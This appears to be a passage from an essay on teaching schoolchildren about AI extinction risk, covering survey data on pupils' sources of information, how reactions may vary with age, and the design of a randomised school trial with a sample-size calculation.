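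The usual defence of these lessons is that pupils will hear about the risks anyway. In the survey by Bergh and colleagues, 74.1% of pupils used social media to find out about AI, and only 35.6% asked teachers. Gallup found that 59% of school pupils had talked to their parents about AI, and that 83% of those, or about half of all pupils, had discussed how it may affect the world in the future. If a teacher refuses to discuss AI's future, a worried pupil may be left with videos whose makers earn more when people are alarmed.

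These figures only partly support the reply. Pupils who look up AI online may find homework tips or deepfakes, and a conversation about the future may be about jobs. Nobody has counted how many thirteen-year-olds have come across the argument about extinction. Hrynowski told Walsh that young people are less anxious and less angry about AI when a trusted adult such as a teacher guides them. But he was talking about guidance on using AI to learn, which is very different from discussing extinction.

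Suppose that in a class of 30, a video has already frightened six pupils and the other 24 have never thought about the subject. A good lesson calms four of the six but frightens three of the 24, so the number of frightened pupils falls from six to five. If the video had frightened only two pupils, and the lesson calmed both but frightened three of the other 28, the number would rise from two to three. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a lesson's overall effect depends on how many pupils are already worried, which a teacher could find out with an anonymous question beforehand.

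A teacher who plans no lesson on extinction can still answer questions or talk to a worried pupil after class. Refusing to answer is much harder to defend than leaving out the lesson, because a child who asks whether AI will kill everyone already has the idea, and an embarrassed change of subject may suggest that the answer is yes.

### What changes with age

None of this AI research included pupils under 12. The youngest participants were 12 in the Australian workshop, 13 in the Youth Council's research and 14 in Gallup's. Claims about how a nine-year-old would react to a lesson on extinction therefore rest on general knowledge of children. Young children find it harder to distinguish what could happen from what will, and they depend more on adults to tell them whether they are safe.

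Many pupils can probably follow the argument by 14 or 15, as Stoor's survey in Sweden suggested. Understanding it may frighten them more, because the conclusion is then harder to dismiss.

Older teenagers also have more immediate reasons to worry, since they are choosing courses and careers. Gallup found that a much smaller share of younger respondents than older ones thought AI tools were very likely to make learning harder. An eighteen-year-old may hear a lesson on superintelligence as another reason her degree is pointless, even if the teacher never mentions work.

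As teenagers get older, they can also do more about AI risks. They can soon vote, join a campaign without a parent's permission and study the subject at university. In a 2024 poll of 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 18 that TIME reported, 80% already thought it important for lawmakers to address the risks of AI.

### The trial that would settle it

Researchers could settle much of this with a trial that randomly assigns schools to one of three courses. Every class would get the same number of hours:

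1. Present harms only.
2. Present harms and the argument about extinction.
3. Present harms and the argument about extinction, with time for what people are doing about it and something the class can do.

Comparing the first two courses would show whether the argument itself distresses pupils. Comparing the last two would test Angelou's remedies. Researchers should assign each school to a single course, because pupils in different classes talk to each other.

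Researchers would survey pupils before the course, a week after it and six months later. The questionnaire should cover worry about AI, general anxiety, sleep, and difficulty with schoolwork, so that healthy concern doesn't count as harm. It should also test understanding, including whether pupils can say which steps of the argument remain unproven. This would help identify a course that calms pupils by convincing them that nothing could go wrong.

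The trial would have to be fairly large. Detecting a small difference between two courses, about a fifth of a standard deviation in pupils' scores, takes roughly 400 pupils per course if researchers assign pupils individually. Assigning whole classes takes more, because classmates resemble each other and each extra pupil from the same class adds less information. With 25 pupils per class and a typical intraclass correlation of 0.05, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2, to about 880 per course. If each school provides one class, that means about 36 schools per course, or 108 schools and 2,700 pupils across three courses, for each age group.

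An ethics committee would probably want researchers to start with 17-year-olds, get parents' consent, have a counsellor available and stop if too many pupils became distressed. It might object to the second course, which explains a danger without helping pupils think about what to do. But pupils get roughly the same thing from a single alarming video, and a rushed teacher may already be teaching this way.

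The researchers should also publish more than the average score, because a course could leave 24 pupils in a class unaffected and one unable to sleep, and the average would barely change.
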